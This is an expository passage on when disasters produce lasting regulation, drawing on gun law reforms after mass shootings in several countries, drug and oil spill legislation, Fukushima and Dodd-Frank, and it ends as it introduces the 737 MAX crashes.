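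Supporters of gun control are sometimes the more active side after a shooting. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) found that signatures on gun control petitions rose sharply after widely reported shootings, while signatures on gun-rights petitions hardly changed on average. Gun-rights supporters may have less need to mobilise because they usually want to keep existing law and already have an organisation to defend it.

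The Stanford Daily describes a study by Eric Baldwin, Takuma Iwasaki and John Donohue of political contributions between 2000 and 2024. After a fatal school shooting, pro-gun groups gave 31 per cent more to candidates in competitive House districts, and 2,820 per cent more if the election was less than two months away. The starting amount was probably small, given the size of that last increase. Baldwin thinks the money neutralises public anger and so prevents federal action, but confirming that would require evidence that the money changed elections or votes in Congress. The contributions may mostly help candidates who already opposed gun control.

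The gun lobby cannot block every gun control law. The 2022 act passed despite the NRA's opposition, at a time when lawsuits over its leaders' spending had weakened the organisation. Laws are much easier to pass with the NRA's support. After Sandy Hook, Florida's legislators approved a gun control measure that the NRA backed, and only one of the 160 voted against it.

### Would the proposed laws have prevented the attacks?

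Opponents of gun control often say that the laws proposed after a shooting would not have stopped it, as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas did on the day of the Uvalde attack. The argument is strong against some proposals. The Sandy Hook gunman used weapons that his mother had bought legally, so background checks on private sales would have made no difference. His rifle also complied with Connecticut's existing ban on many assault weapons. The extra checks in the 2022 act might not have stopped the Uvalde gunman either, because he had no known criminal record or history of mental illness, according to the governor of Texas.

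The argument is much weaker against a higher minimum age for buying rifles. The Uvalde gunman bought two rifles from a dealer within days of turning 18, and the Parkland gunman also bought his at 18. A minimum age of 21 would have blocked those purchases, though either man might have obtained a gun some other way.

A law can also be worth having even if it would not have prevented the disaster that prompted it. The black lung provisions of the 1969 coal law are an example. Mass shootings cause about one in 900 gun deaths, so a gun law's effect on other gun deaths usually matters more.

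The research institute RAND reviews the evidence on the effects of gun laws in *The Science of Gun Policy*, which reached its fourth edition in 2024. It counts only studies that seriously try to separate a law's effects from other causes, and grades the evidence as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive, the highest grade. It found limited evidence that banning high-capacity magazines reduces mass shootings, and inconclusive evidence on whether banning assault weapons does. This gives Cruz's argument some support, but mass shootings are so rare that a study could easily miss a useful reduction.

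The evidence on everyday gun deaths is stronger. RAND gave its highest grade to the finding that laws requiring owners to keep guns away from children reduce gun suicides and accidental shootings among young people. It found moderate evidence that background checks by dealers reduce gun homicides. Cruz was wrong if he meant that gun laws in general do not prevent deaths, although RAND's findings do not show that every proposed restriction would prevent them.

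The case for looser gun laws has to meet the same standard. Individual armed citizens have stopped attackers, as supporters of these laws argue they can. But RAND also gave its highest grade to evidence that gun homicides rise when states make concealed-carry permits easier to get, or let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat. Florida and Texas both expanded the use of armed school staff after school shootings, but RAND found no studies of this policy that met its standards.

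## Countries that tightened gun law after a mass shooting

Australia, Britain and New Zealand have each banned whole classes of gun after a mass shooting, and people often cite them as proof that a government can learn from a disaster. Australia passed further laws after the attack on Bondi Beach in December 2025. Norway also tightened its law after a massacre, but took much longer.

| Attack | People killed | Main change | Time to approval |
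|---|---|---|---|
| Dunblane, Britain, March 1996 | 17 | Ban on handguns | 11 months for most, 20 for the rest |
| Port Arthur, Australia, April 1996 | 35 | Ban on semi-automatic rifles and on semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns | 12 days |
| Oslo and Utøya, Norway, July 2011 | 77 | Ban on some semi-automatic rifles | Nearly 7 years |
| Christchurch, New Zealand, March 2019 | 51 | Ban on most semi-automatic guns | 26 days |
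| Bondi Beach, Australia, December 2025 | 15 | State limit on guns per owner; federal buyback and stricter checks | 10 days (state), 37 days (federal) |

### Britain after Hungerford and Dunblane

Britain had a mass shooting before Dunblane. In August 1987 Michael Ryan killed 16 people in his home town of Hungerford with guns he owned legally. The next year Parliament banned most semi-automatic rifles and some shotguns, according to *Rampage Shootings and Gun Control*, Hurka's study of the political response to such attacks in Western Europe. The ban did not cover handguns, although Ryan had used one.

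In March 1996 Thomas Hamilton took four legally owned handguns into a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland, and killed 16 children and a teacher. A new group, the Snowdrop Campaign, collected 750,000 signatures for a complete ban on handguns. An official inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen recommended stricter rules but not a ban. Some Conservative MPs openly wanted a ban, and the Conservative government went further than Cullen by prohibiting about 95 per cent of handguns, all but those of the smallest calibre. Sixty-three Conservatives voted against the bill, which passed with opposition support. Labour won the general election in May 1997, and a month later the House of Commons voted by 384 to 181 to ban the rest.

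Britain did not tighten its gun law after every mass shooting. In June 2010 a taxi driver in Cumbria killed 12 people with a licensed shotgun and rifle. The main proposal afterwards was a modest one, to require a medical certificate from anyone applying for a gun licence. But the Snowdrop Campaign had dissolved, the new prime minister, David Cameron, opposed hasty legislation, and his coalition stayed united behind him, so the law did not change. The government made medical checks compulsory only in 2021, a few months after another licensed owner had killed five people in Plymouth.

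### Australia after Port Arthur

Two shootings in Melbourne in 1987 killed seven and eight people, and one in Sydney in 1991 killed seven. Australia's states make its gun laws, and when their leaders met in December 1987 they could not agree on common rules. Barrie Unsworth, the premier of New South Wales, predicted no reform until there was a massacre in Tasmania, one of the states with the loosest laws. He lost an election three months later, after gun owners campaigned against his proposed gun laws. In 1990 a national committee on violence recommended many of the measures that Australia later adopted.

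On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, in Tasmania. Twelve days later federal and state ministers approved the National Firearms Agreement. It banned most owners from having the fastest-firing rifles and shotguns, and required every gun to be registered and every owner to show a genuine reason for having one. Each state had to pass its own law to put the agreement into effect. John Howard, the conservative prime minister, had won a large majority eight weeks before the shooting. He paid for the surrendered guns with a one-off income tax levy and threatened to hold a referendum to take over the states' powers if they refused. Hurka writes that Howard more or less forced the reluctant states, including Tasmania, to comply.

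### New Zealand after Christchurch

New Zealand had also responded narrowly to an earlier attack. A man killed 13 people at Aramoana in 1990, and two years later parliament required a special permit for "military-style" semi-automatics. Owners could still buy similar guns on an ordinary licence and fit large magazines to them. In 1997 a review by the retired judge Thomas Thorp recommended a gun register, but successive governments failed to create one.

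On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. New Zealand's government restricted many semi-automatics by order within a week, then introduced a bill to ban them. According to the Hugo Group, which follows New Zealand politics, the bill had its first reading on 2 April, a committee reported on 8 April, and parliament passed it on 10 April. The vote was 119 to 1, with only the small ACT party opposed. A second law, in June 2020, created the register that Thorp had recommended 23 years before, as the police minister noted in a statement published by Scoop. National, the main opposition party, had voted for the ban but opposed the second law.

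### Norway's slower response

In July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and 69 others in a shooting at a political youth camp on the island of Utøya. He had bought his rifle and pistol legally. The following year an official commission recommended a ban on semi-automatic weapons, although most of its report was about failures by the police and other authorities. Norway's parliament passed a new firearms law in 2018, and it took effect in June 2021, almost ten years after the attack.

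Norway had the highest death toll of the five cases and the slowest reform. It also had many hunters, and much of the public argument was about the police, Breivik's sanity and far-right extremism. Even so, the commission's proposal survived after attention had peaked, which is unusual.

### Australia after Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 a father and son attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. They had obtained their guns legally, although the security services had flagged one of them in 2019, according to JURIST's *Australia passes strict gun control and hate crime legislation*.

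New South Wales acted first. Before the end of the month, it had limited most owners to four guns and farmers to ten, and allowed only farmers to own some fast-firing types (NSW Government, *Tighter gun laws, reforms to bolster community safety pass NSW Parliament*, 2025). Western Australia had already adopted a similar limit in 2024.

The federal parliament passed its own law on 20 January 2026. The law set up a national buyback, tightened import rules and let the intelligence services contribute to background checks, according to The Times of Israel's *Australian MPs pass stricter gun, hate crime laws* (2026). The lower house approved it by 96 votes to 45, with the conservative Liberal and National parties opposed. The government had planned one bill on guns and hate speech but split it in two, 1News (2026) reported. It could then pass the gun bill with the Greens' support and the hate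 speech bill with the Liberals' support.

Newswav's *Australian parliament backs sweeping gun buyback and tighter licence laws* reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, argued the gunmen would have held no guns if the whole national package had been in force. But much of that package depends on the states, which still issue the licences, and most have been slow to act. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reported that by late October 2026 New South Wales was the only state to have joined the buyback. The Australian Capital Territory, which is not a state, had joined in August. Tasmania's lower house passed a gun bill by 16 votes to 15, but The Point's *Tasmania’s new firearm legislation falls short of National Cabinet agreement* judges it much weaker than the country's leaders had agreed. The Point belongs to a think tank that favours stricter gun laws.

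The buyback in New South Wales opened on 2 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026), the state's new limits may affect up to 274,000 guns and about 50,000 licence holders, and owners receive between 450 and 1,000 Australian dollars for most guns. It is too early to know how many people will comply.

Money may explain some of the states' reluctance. In 1996 the federal levy paid for the guns, but this time a state that joins has to share the cost. The federal opposition supported the 1996 reforms but not these. Party loyalty cannot fully explain the reluctance, because Labor passed the federal law and also governed Western Australia and Victoria when they had yet to join.

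### Seventeen shootings in Western Europe

Successful gun law reforms are much better known than failed ones. In 2001, a licensed gun owner killed 14 politicians in the regional parliament in Zug, Switzerland. The gun laws stayed the same, and few people outside the country remember the attack. Belgium, by contrast, overhauled its law soon after an 18-year-old bought a rifle in Antwerp in 2006 and killed a woman and a child in the street. Hurka begins with these two cases and warns that most earlier research covered only the famous ones, which are hardly representative.

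To avoid that bias, he looked for every attack in Western Europe between 1990 and 2010 in which someone killed at least two people in a public place with a legally owned gun. He found 17, in nine countries. Twelve led to a political debate about gun law, and six of those led to a change in the law. Dunblane was the only one that led to a large-scale ban.

Hurka first asked why some shootings started a debate. He used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions under which an outcome nearly always occurs. Each shooting gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits a description. For "many deaths", for example, 14 deaths counted as a full fit and three as no fit, with seven as the dividing line. He found two routes:

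debate = (Green party in parliament *and* no election soon) *or* (many deaths *and* heavy news coverage)

Green parties appear in the formula because they tended to be the parties that campaigned for gun control. They seem to have feared looking opportunistic when an election was close. The formula fits the data very well, with a consistency of 0.97 out of 1, but this is less impressive given that four conditions, each present or absent, give 16 possible combinations, almost one for every shooting.

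For the second question, why some debates changed the law, Hurka wrote a short history of each of the 12 cases and rated them on several conditions. His ratings can be grouped like this:

| Opponents of reform | Public pressure | Debates | Laws changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | Strong or weak | 4 | 0 |
| Divided or absent | Strong | 3 | 3 |
| Divided or absent | Weak | 5 | 3 |

Hurka concludes that public pressure explains the most, but on his own ratings, opponents' unity predicts the outcomes slightly better. Predicting a new law whenever opponents were not united is right in 10 of the 12 cases, while predicting one whenever public pressure was strong is right in 8. The two conditions affect each other, since a large petition can split a governing party, and an early concession can stop a campaign from growing. Hurka also knew the outcomes when he made the ratings, which may have made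 him more likely to rate a party as united if it had won.

The three laws that changed without strong public pressure followed shootings in Erfurt, Nanterre and Antwerp. In each country, politicians had already been working on gun law. Gun owners' groups had helped to weaken a new German firearms act, which parliament passed on the morning of the Erfurt school shooting in April 2002. Parliament soon tightened the law further. This supports Kingdon's view that a proposal has to exist before the policy window opens. But gun control had also been on the agenda in Switzerland for years, and it still did not pass after the Zug shooting.

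Other conditions mattered less than one might expect. Some laws changed after shootings that people explained in many competing ways, such as by violent films or school security, while others stayed the same even though nearly everyone talked about guns. Countries with fewer veto players and fewer gun owners passed broader reforms, though Belgium passed a substantial reform despite having many of both. Change was also more likely if the killer had used a handgun. Hurka suggests that this is because people see handguns as more dangerous, and because stricter rules on them inconvenience fewer voters, since fewer Europeans own handguns than hunting guns.

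### What the well-known reforms share

In all the quick reforms, the government could assemble a majority and no opponent had the power to block the law. Some governments needed votes they did not control. The British Conservatives relied on opposition votes, Howard did not control the state parliaments, and Australia's Labor government needed the Greens in 2026. But none of them faced a hurdle comparable to the 60-vote threshold that defeated wider background checks in the US Senate.

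In Britain and Australia in 1996, conservative governments passed the bans, and in New Zealand the main conservative party supported the first law. Gun owners who disliked these laws had no large party to turn to. The exception came after the Bondi Beach shooting, when Australia's main conservative parties opposed the federal law. The states have also been slowest to carry out this reform.

Most of these governments had earlier proposals or policies to draw on. Australia had the proposals of 1990, New Zealand had Thorp's review, and after Bondi ministers could copy the 1996 buyback. Britain is a weaker example, because its official inquiry did not recommend a handgun ban. But a ban is simple to draft, and Parliament already had a list of prohibited weapons, which it had extended after Hungerford.

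The number of owners affected varied more. Fewer than 1 per cent of people in Britain had a handgun, and New Zealand's ban exempted many ordinary hunting and farm guns. Australia's 1996 ban covered guns that were common on farms, and owners handed in about 650,000 of them. The strength of organised opposition also varied. Tens of thousands of Australian gun owners marched against the 1996 reforms, and Howard wore a bulletproof vest when he addressed one hostile crowd. Reform is probably easier when few owners are affected and opposition is weak, but Australia tightened its law without either advantage.

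A country can tighten gun law without a mass campaign. New Zealand's parliament acted so quickly that nobody had time to organise one. In Britain, where the first ban took 11 months, the Snowdrop campaign was important. Campaigning may make up for a lack of speed, because a government that waits needs somebody to keep attention on the issue.

### Whether the reforms lasted

Britain's handgun ban has lasted almost thirty years under governments of both main parties. Owners surrendered about 162,000 handguns.

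Australia's 1996 bans have also lasted, and the states restricted handguns further after a student killed two people at a Melbourne university in 2002. Other parts of the agreement have weakened. In 2017 the researchers Philip Alpers and Amélie Rossetti reported that no state or territory had ever fully complied with it, and that several had relaxed the 28-day wait for people who already owned a gun. The country now has more than 4 million guns, according to The Point's *The gun buyback can work, NSW shows us how* (2026). That is probably more than before Port Arthur, although the population has grown by about half. A national register, which Alpine Observer's *Hate group ban and gun reform laws pass Senate* (2026) calls "long-promised", is still unfinished.

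Gun owners also punished some of the politicians responsible for the gun laws. In 1998 One Nation, a new right-wing party that opposed the laws, won 11 of the 89 seats in Queensland's parliament, largely at the expense of the conservatives. The MP who tried and failed to cancel the New South Wales buyback in September 2026 warned that the buyback would drive voters to far-right parties, according to *Gun debate gagged, motion to disallow buyback fails* (Crosby, 2026).

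In New Zealand, owners handed in about 56,000 newly banned guns. Without a register, nobody knew how many there were, and official estimates ranged from 55,000 to 240,000. Owners could therefore have handed in anywhere from less than a quarter of the guns to almost all of them.

The law also gave its opponents a cause. Nicole McKee, a former spokeswoman for a gun owners' council, entered parliament for ACT in 2020, when the party grew from one seat to ten. By the end of 2023 she was the minister responsible for firearms. She said in *Licenced firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill* (New Zealand Government, 2026) that the laws of 2019 and 2020 had been rushed through with almost no consultation and had treated licensed owners as villains. The committee had six days for the 2019 bill, which lends some support to her first complaint.

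McKee replaced the whole Arms Act in 2026, and most of the new law took effect on 23 September. According to the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026), the law sets up a regulator that the government describes as independent of the police, gives owners a new way to challenge licensing decisions, relaxes various permit rules and bars gang members from holding licences. This time the public had months to comment. The New Zealand Deerstalkers' Association reported that people sent in more than 8,000 submissions and that the committee was unanimous on all its recommendations.

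New Zealand's 2019 ban on military-style semi-automatics survived the rewrite of its gun law. The New Zealand Labour Party (2025), which had passed the ban, said that McKee had campaigned to deregulate these guns and had failed. The Justice Committee's *Arms Bill Select Committee Report* still treats "prohibited firearms" as a separate class, for which pest controllers need a special endorsement. The register also remains. McKee could change who enforced the law and how owners were treated, but apparently could not find a majority for making the banned guns legal again. If the ban is still in force in 2029, it will count as lasting regulation, even though parliament has repealed the act that contained it.

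## When one disaster leads to lasting regulation

Hurka searched for every shooting of a certain kind, and the results make governments look worse than the famous gun reforms do. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt and his colleagues at Uppsala University have made similar comparisons for floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters.

### Studies of many disasters

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, tested whether countries prepare better after a bad run of disasters. Under a United Nations plan adopted in 2005, governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and emergency planning. The study calculated how much the average score of each of 85 countries changed from 2007–11 to 2011–15. It then compared that change with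 the disasters the country had suffered between 2007 and 2011, relative to its own past. The disaster records covered 10,976 events since 1970.

Sixty-three countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not clearly report more of it, whether severity was measured by deaths, people affected or economic losses. If anything, they reported slightly less. Chile and Japan both had losses several times their usual level, Chile's mostly from the 2010 earthquake and Japan's from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase, while Japan's did not change.

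This is strong evidence against the idea that disasters generally lead to prevention, but the study could easily miss particular cases. Governments scored themselves. The starting score also covers the same years as the disasters, so a government that reformed soon after a flood in 2008 would have raised its starting score and shown less improvement later. Every country in the sample had at least one disaster in those years, so there is no comparison with countries that had none. The scores were also about natural hazards, so Japan's may not have reflected the new nuclear regulator it created in 2012 or the much stricter reactor standards it imposed in 2013.

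National scores may also leave out what cities do. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) compared 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019 with 673 recent disasters. Disasters again had little influence overall. The main exception was that cities in politically stable countries that appoint officials on merit took more measures against a type of disaster after it had caused large economic losses. Deaths made almost no difference. Cities in regions with frequent disasters took fewer measures against other hazards, perhaps because officials were preparing only for what had just happened. Rich countries lose more money in a disaster and tend to have more capable governments, so wealth may explain part of the pattern.

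Nobody has a reliable count of how often disasters change policy, because most researchers study one flood or storm at a time. They also tend to look for dramatic new laws, but much of what officials learn leads to technical changes that attract little notice and may come years later. Public anger doesn't always prevent reform. Britain made several major reforms to its flood management after floods in 2007, despite widespread blame and criticism, but little changed after the 2011 Brisbane floods, which the Australian media treated as a failure of government.

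Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), studied aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes to find out when attention leads to new policy. He concluded that new policy requires news coverage, concern among a large part of the public, groups that campaign on the issue, and existing policy ideas. The aviation security rules of 2001, which drew on older proposals, fit this conclusion well.

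News coverage of earthquakes and hurricanes differs most when there is no disaster to report. Birkland analysed 345 *New York Times* stories about earthquakes and 376 about hurricanes from 1990 to 2002. Of the earthquake stories, 210 were not about a particular earthquake. These were often articles on other subjects, such as the site of a nuclear plant, that discussed earthquake risk. Only 13 of the hurricane stories were not about a particular hurricane.

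American disaster law gradually provided more money for prevention. A 1988 act gave states prevention money equal to 10 per cent of certain federal repair grants, and Congress later raised the share to 15 and then 20 per cent. But a state had to have a disaster before it could get this money, and by mid-1996 the programme had spent less than 2 per cent of the amount spent on general disaster relief. Birkland thought the country lost many of its gains in prevention after September 2001, when terrorism took priority. He later found, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, that this shift had weakened the government's ability to manage disasters before Hurricane Katrina.

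### Two drug disasters

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. The drug was dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Nobody had tested the product for safety, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Since 1933, Congress had been considering a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the two sides had resolved most of their arguments by 1937, but the bill was stalled.

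The deaths led Congress to pass the bill and also made it stricter. According to *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the public outcry reshaped the drug provisions so that a company had to prove to the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it. Under the old law, the agency could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which meant a solution in alcohol, and the medicine contained no alcohol.

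Under the new law, a company could still sell a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, and it did not have to prove that the drug worked. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, but according to an FDA historian, he was mainly concerned with high prices and extravagant advertising. In July 1962, with his bill losing momentum, Kefauver told the press about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe.

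Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market. But the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the manufacturer had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in trials. At least 207 of them were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities. President Kennedy signed Kefauver's amendments on 10 October 1962, less than three months after the news broke.

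The amendments' main reform required companies to prove that their drugs were effective. This had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative that harmed unborn children. The final law left out Kefauver's most ambitious plans for lowering prices. A disaster can apparently get a bill through Congress even if its sponsor began it for different reasons. Both laws have lasted, and American drug companies still have to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it.

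### Two oil spills

The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 also revived bills that Congress had been discussing for years. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made shipowners liable for much more of the cost of a spill and gradually banned single-hulled oil tankers from American waters. Nobody in either chamber voted against the final version. *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later* (2022) cites figures showing that spill incidents fell from 8,177 in 1990 to 3,304 in 2009, although the law was probably not the only reason.

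In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico, nearly 20 times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* had lost. Congress passed no law comparable to the one that followed that earlier spill. The House approved a drilling bill in July, but the Senate never voted on it. A 2012 act sent most of the fines to the Gulf states, mainly as relief. *The Need for Improved Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2012) criticized most of the prevention proposals as too narrow because they concentrated on the device that had failed to seal the well.

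Attention to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill faded quickly. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, counted articles on offshore oil and gas in two leading newspapers. There were 20 in March 2010, more than 200 in May, and not many more than usual by August. In March 2010, Americans put energy production ahead of the environment by 7 percentage points. In May they favored the environment by 16 points, but by the following March they favored energy again, by 9. In the 14 years before the spill, the offshore regulator's staff testified at only one congressional hearing about regulation. They testified at 13 in 2010, seven in 2011 and three in 2012.

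The different responses to the two spills probably have more to do with what Congress was doing beforehand than with the spills themselves. By 1989, Congress had been arguing for years about how to deal with oil spills. But according to Carrigan, every relevant law between 1995 and the 2010 spill had mainly encouraged offshore exploration or raised revenue from it. President Obama had announced an expansion of drilling weeks before the explosion. Restrictions on deep-water drilling also threatened jobs along the Gulf coast, while requiring double hulls only made shipping oil somewhat more expensive.

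Regulators did more than Congress. In October 2010 they issued one rule on the design and testing of wells and another that required every operator to have a plan for managing safety. The second rule made the industry's recommended practice compulsory. The regulator had discussed the idea with the industry since the early 1990s and had started drafting a rule in 2006, but it made the plans mandatory only after the spill. The second rule was still in force ten years later, so Deepwater Horizon led to some lasting regulation. In 2019 the Trump administration loosened the requirements for wells, although POGO's *Trump Administration Pulls Punches in Drilling Safety Rollback* found that some of the cuts were milder than first proposed.

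The most visible response was to break up the Minerals Management Service, which had leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected their payments and regulated their safety. Carrigan found that dividing these tasks among three agencies changed little about how the staff worked together. He defends such symbolic responses in some circumstances because they can delay drastic measures until public opinion has settled. That makes sense if calm opinion is the better guide, but people learned nothing in the year after the spill to suggest that a blowout was less likely than they had thought in May 2010. Their priorities may have changed back only because they were no longer watching oil pour into the sea.

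### One accident, many governments

Countries responded differently to the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011. Within days Germany shut its oldest reactors, and that summer its parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Italy voted in a referendum against returning to nuclear power, and Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors. Most other countries with reactors, including the United States, France, Britain, China and India, kept using them and mainly reviewed their safety. Japan itself had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024.

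Domestic politics explains much of why Germany responded differently from other governments. The accident's cause, its victims and the company to blame cannot explain the difference, because they were the same for every government. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's coalition gave the reactors an average of 12 extra years, against strong public opposition, but abandoned this policy a few months later. Germany thus had a ready proposal, an organised anti-nuclear movement with a party in parliament, and no large party left to oppose closure.

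Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power is disputed. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because power stations burned more coal, which polluted the air. The FAA had refused to require infant seats on aircraft because it expected a similar side effect. Supporters of the phase-out reply that it also removed the risk of a severe accident and stopped the production of more nuclear waste. These benefits are hard to compare with yearly deaths from pollution.

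### The regulatory sine curve

Banks have often weakened the rules that governments imposed on them after a crash. The legal scholar John Coffee named this pattern the "regulatory sine curve" in a 2012 article on the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis. Regulation tightens after a crash and loosens as markets recover.

Coffee applies Mancur Olson's theory of organised interests to scattered investors and well-organised banks. A crash makes it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to take up the investors' cause, and they pass a law. But the law leaves many details to regulators, who need years to write them, and by then most voters have stopped paying attention.

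The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 passed the Senate with 60 votes. It introduced yearly stress tests, which check whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It also created a bureau to protect borrowers, an idea the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007, and called for regulators to write several hundred new rules.

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest oversight from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The bill got 67 votes in the Senate, including 17 from the Democratic caucus, partly because it also helped small local banks. Five years later, Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets. In a review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, but also found that looser rules and less assertive supervision had made it harder to deal with the bank's problems. The old rules might not have saved the bank,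 because rising interest rates had cut the value of its investments and the stress tests of the time mostly assumed that rates would fall in a crisis.

The sine curve metaphor exaggerates the decline, because a sine curve would return regulation to where it started. Most of Dodd-Frank was still in force ten years after it passed, and the largest banks still take stress tests. The 1933 law that created federal deposit insurance also separated ordinary banking from investment banking. The insurance has lasted, although Congress repealed most of the separation in 1999. Financial regulation has grown over the long run, with a partial retreat after each peak, much as Peters and Hogwood found for government activity in general.

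Coffee also used the curve to argue against expiry dates for financial laws, since the public would probably have lost interest by the time of the renewal vote. Roberta Romano, another legal scholar, favours expiry dates as a safeguard against hasty laws. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force unless Congress votes to change it would meet some of her concern without letting opponents end the law by blocking its renewal.

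### The trouble with studying successes

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, write that scholars commonly say new regulation follows tragedies and scandals. Anyone who starts with well-known laws and looks for a disaster before each one can easily get that impression, because in a large country there is nearly always one to find.

Researchers sometimes deliberately study disasters that led to regulatory change. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that their book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises covers cases in which regulation typically changed, because they wanted to know how it changed. They suggest that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change, and note that the American acid rain programme of 1990 did not follow a crisis.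 Their choice of cases suits their question but would be a poor way to find out which disasters lead to regulation.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 disasters lead to lasting regulation, and that a researcher wants to know whether public outrage or a ready proposal matters more. The numbers here are invented:

| | Public outrage | Ready proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the 20 successes | 18 | 14 |
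| Present in the 80 failures | 72 | 16 |
| Success rate when present | 20% | 47% |
| Success rate when absent | 20% | 9% |

In this example, a ready proposal makes success about five times as likely, while outrage makes no difference because it is equally common in successes and failures. A researcher who studied only the successes would conclude that outrage matters more, because 90 per cent of them involved outrage and 70 per cent had a ready proposal.

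Disasters that didn't lead to lasting regulation are harder to find because people forget them, as with the shooting in Zug. Comparing pairs of disasters helps, but a researcher can still choose pairs that suit a theory, and two oil spills 21 years apart differ in many ways besides the one being studied.

### How well the evidence supports each condition

Writers on disasters have suggested many conditions for lasting regulation. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, for example, lists surprise, an identifiable victim and a villain among the things that may make a crisis more likely to change policy. The evidence for six common suggestions is uneven:

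| Condition | Support | Cases in favour | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or divided opposition | Fairly good | European gun debates, Germany after Fukushima | Dodd-Frank passed despite strong opposition |
| Ready proposal | Moderate | Both drug laws, Oil Pollution Act, aviation security in 2001 | Bills failed after Upper Big Branch and Sandy Hook |
| Standing agency | Moderate | Drug law of 1938, drilling rules of 2010 | The mine safety agency left some powers unused before Upper Big Branch |
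| Clear cause | Weak | Elixir sulfanilamide | Farmington, financial crisis of 2008 |
| Identifiable victims | Weak | Elixir sulfanilamide, Dunblane | Sandy Hook |
| Concentrated blame | Weak | *Exxon Valdez* | Deepwater Horizon |

Weak opposition is the best-supported explanation for why one disaster leads to lasting regulation, because the European gun debates Hurka studied include some that failed to produce new laws as well as some that succeeded. Whenever opponents were united, they won. But their unity depends partly on what happens after the disaster, and united opponents can still be outnumbered, as they were on Dodd-Frank.

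A ready proposal seems to matter most for speed. In a study of New York after Hurricane Sandy, Surminski and her co-authors found that the pressure to act at once forced officials to rely on plans and resources they already had. This also narrowed their choices and drew attention away from other risks. Having a proposal is a weak condition, though, because somebody has one after most disasters. Bills that succeeded had often already been through years of hearings and bargaining, as the drug bill had by 1937.

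Victims and villains are as prominent in failed attempts at reform as they are in most accounts of successful reform. Sandy Hook's victims were as young and as easy to identify as Dunblane's. In 2010 the public blamed BP at least as fiercely as it had blamed Exxon, but Congress did much less in response. A clear villain may still help indirectly by making other companies and their allies in the legislature reluctant to defend the industry, as General Motors did in 1966.

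Knowing what caused a disaster helps lawmakers choose an effective remedy, but they often pass laws when the cause is unclear, as they did after the Farmington mine explosion and the 2008 financial crisis, whose causes economists still dispute.

The case for a standing agency rests on fewer comparisons, but it is plausible because an agency can act at several of the seven steps from event to lasting rule. It can investigate the disaster, issue rules without a new statute and enforce them after the public has lost interest. It can also make the case for a new law before a disaster happens. Years before the elixir deaths, the FDA had put together an exhibition, which a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors", of harmful products that were legal under the 1906 law. They included a radium tonic that killed its users and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman.

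## Why some disasters repeat before rules change

A government agency can wait after a first disaster even when it has the power to act and expects a second, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX in the winter of 2018–19.

### Two crashes of the same aircraft

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were nearly new 737 MAXs. Each time, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash, because the FAA had let Boeing leave it out of the flight manual.

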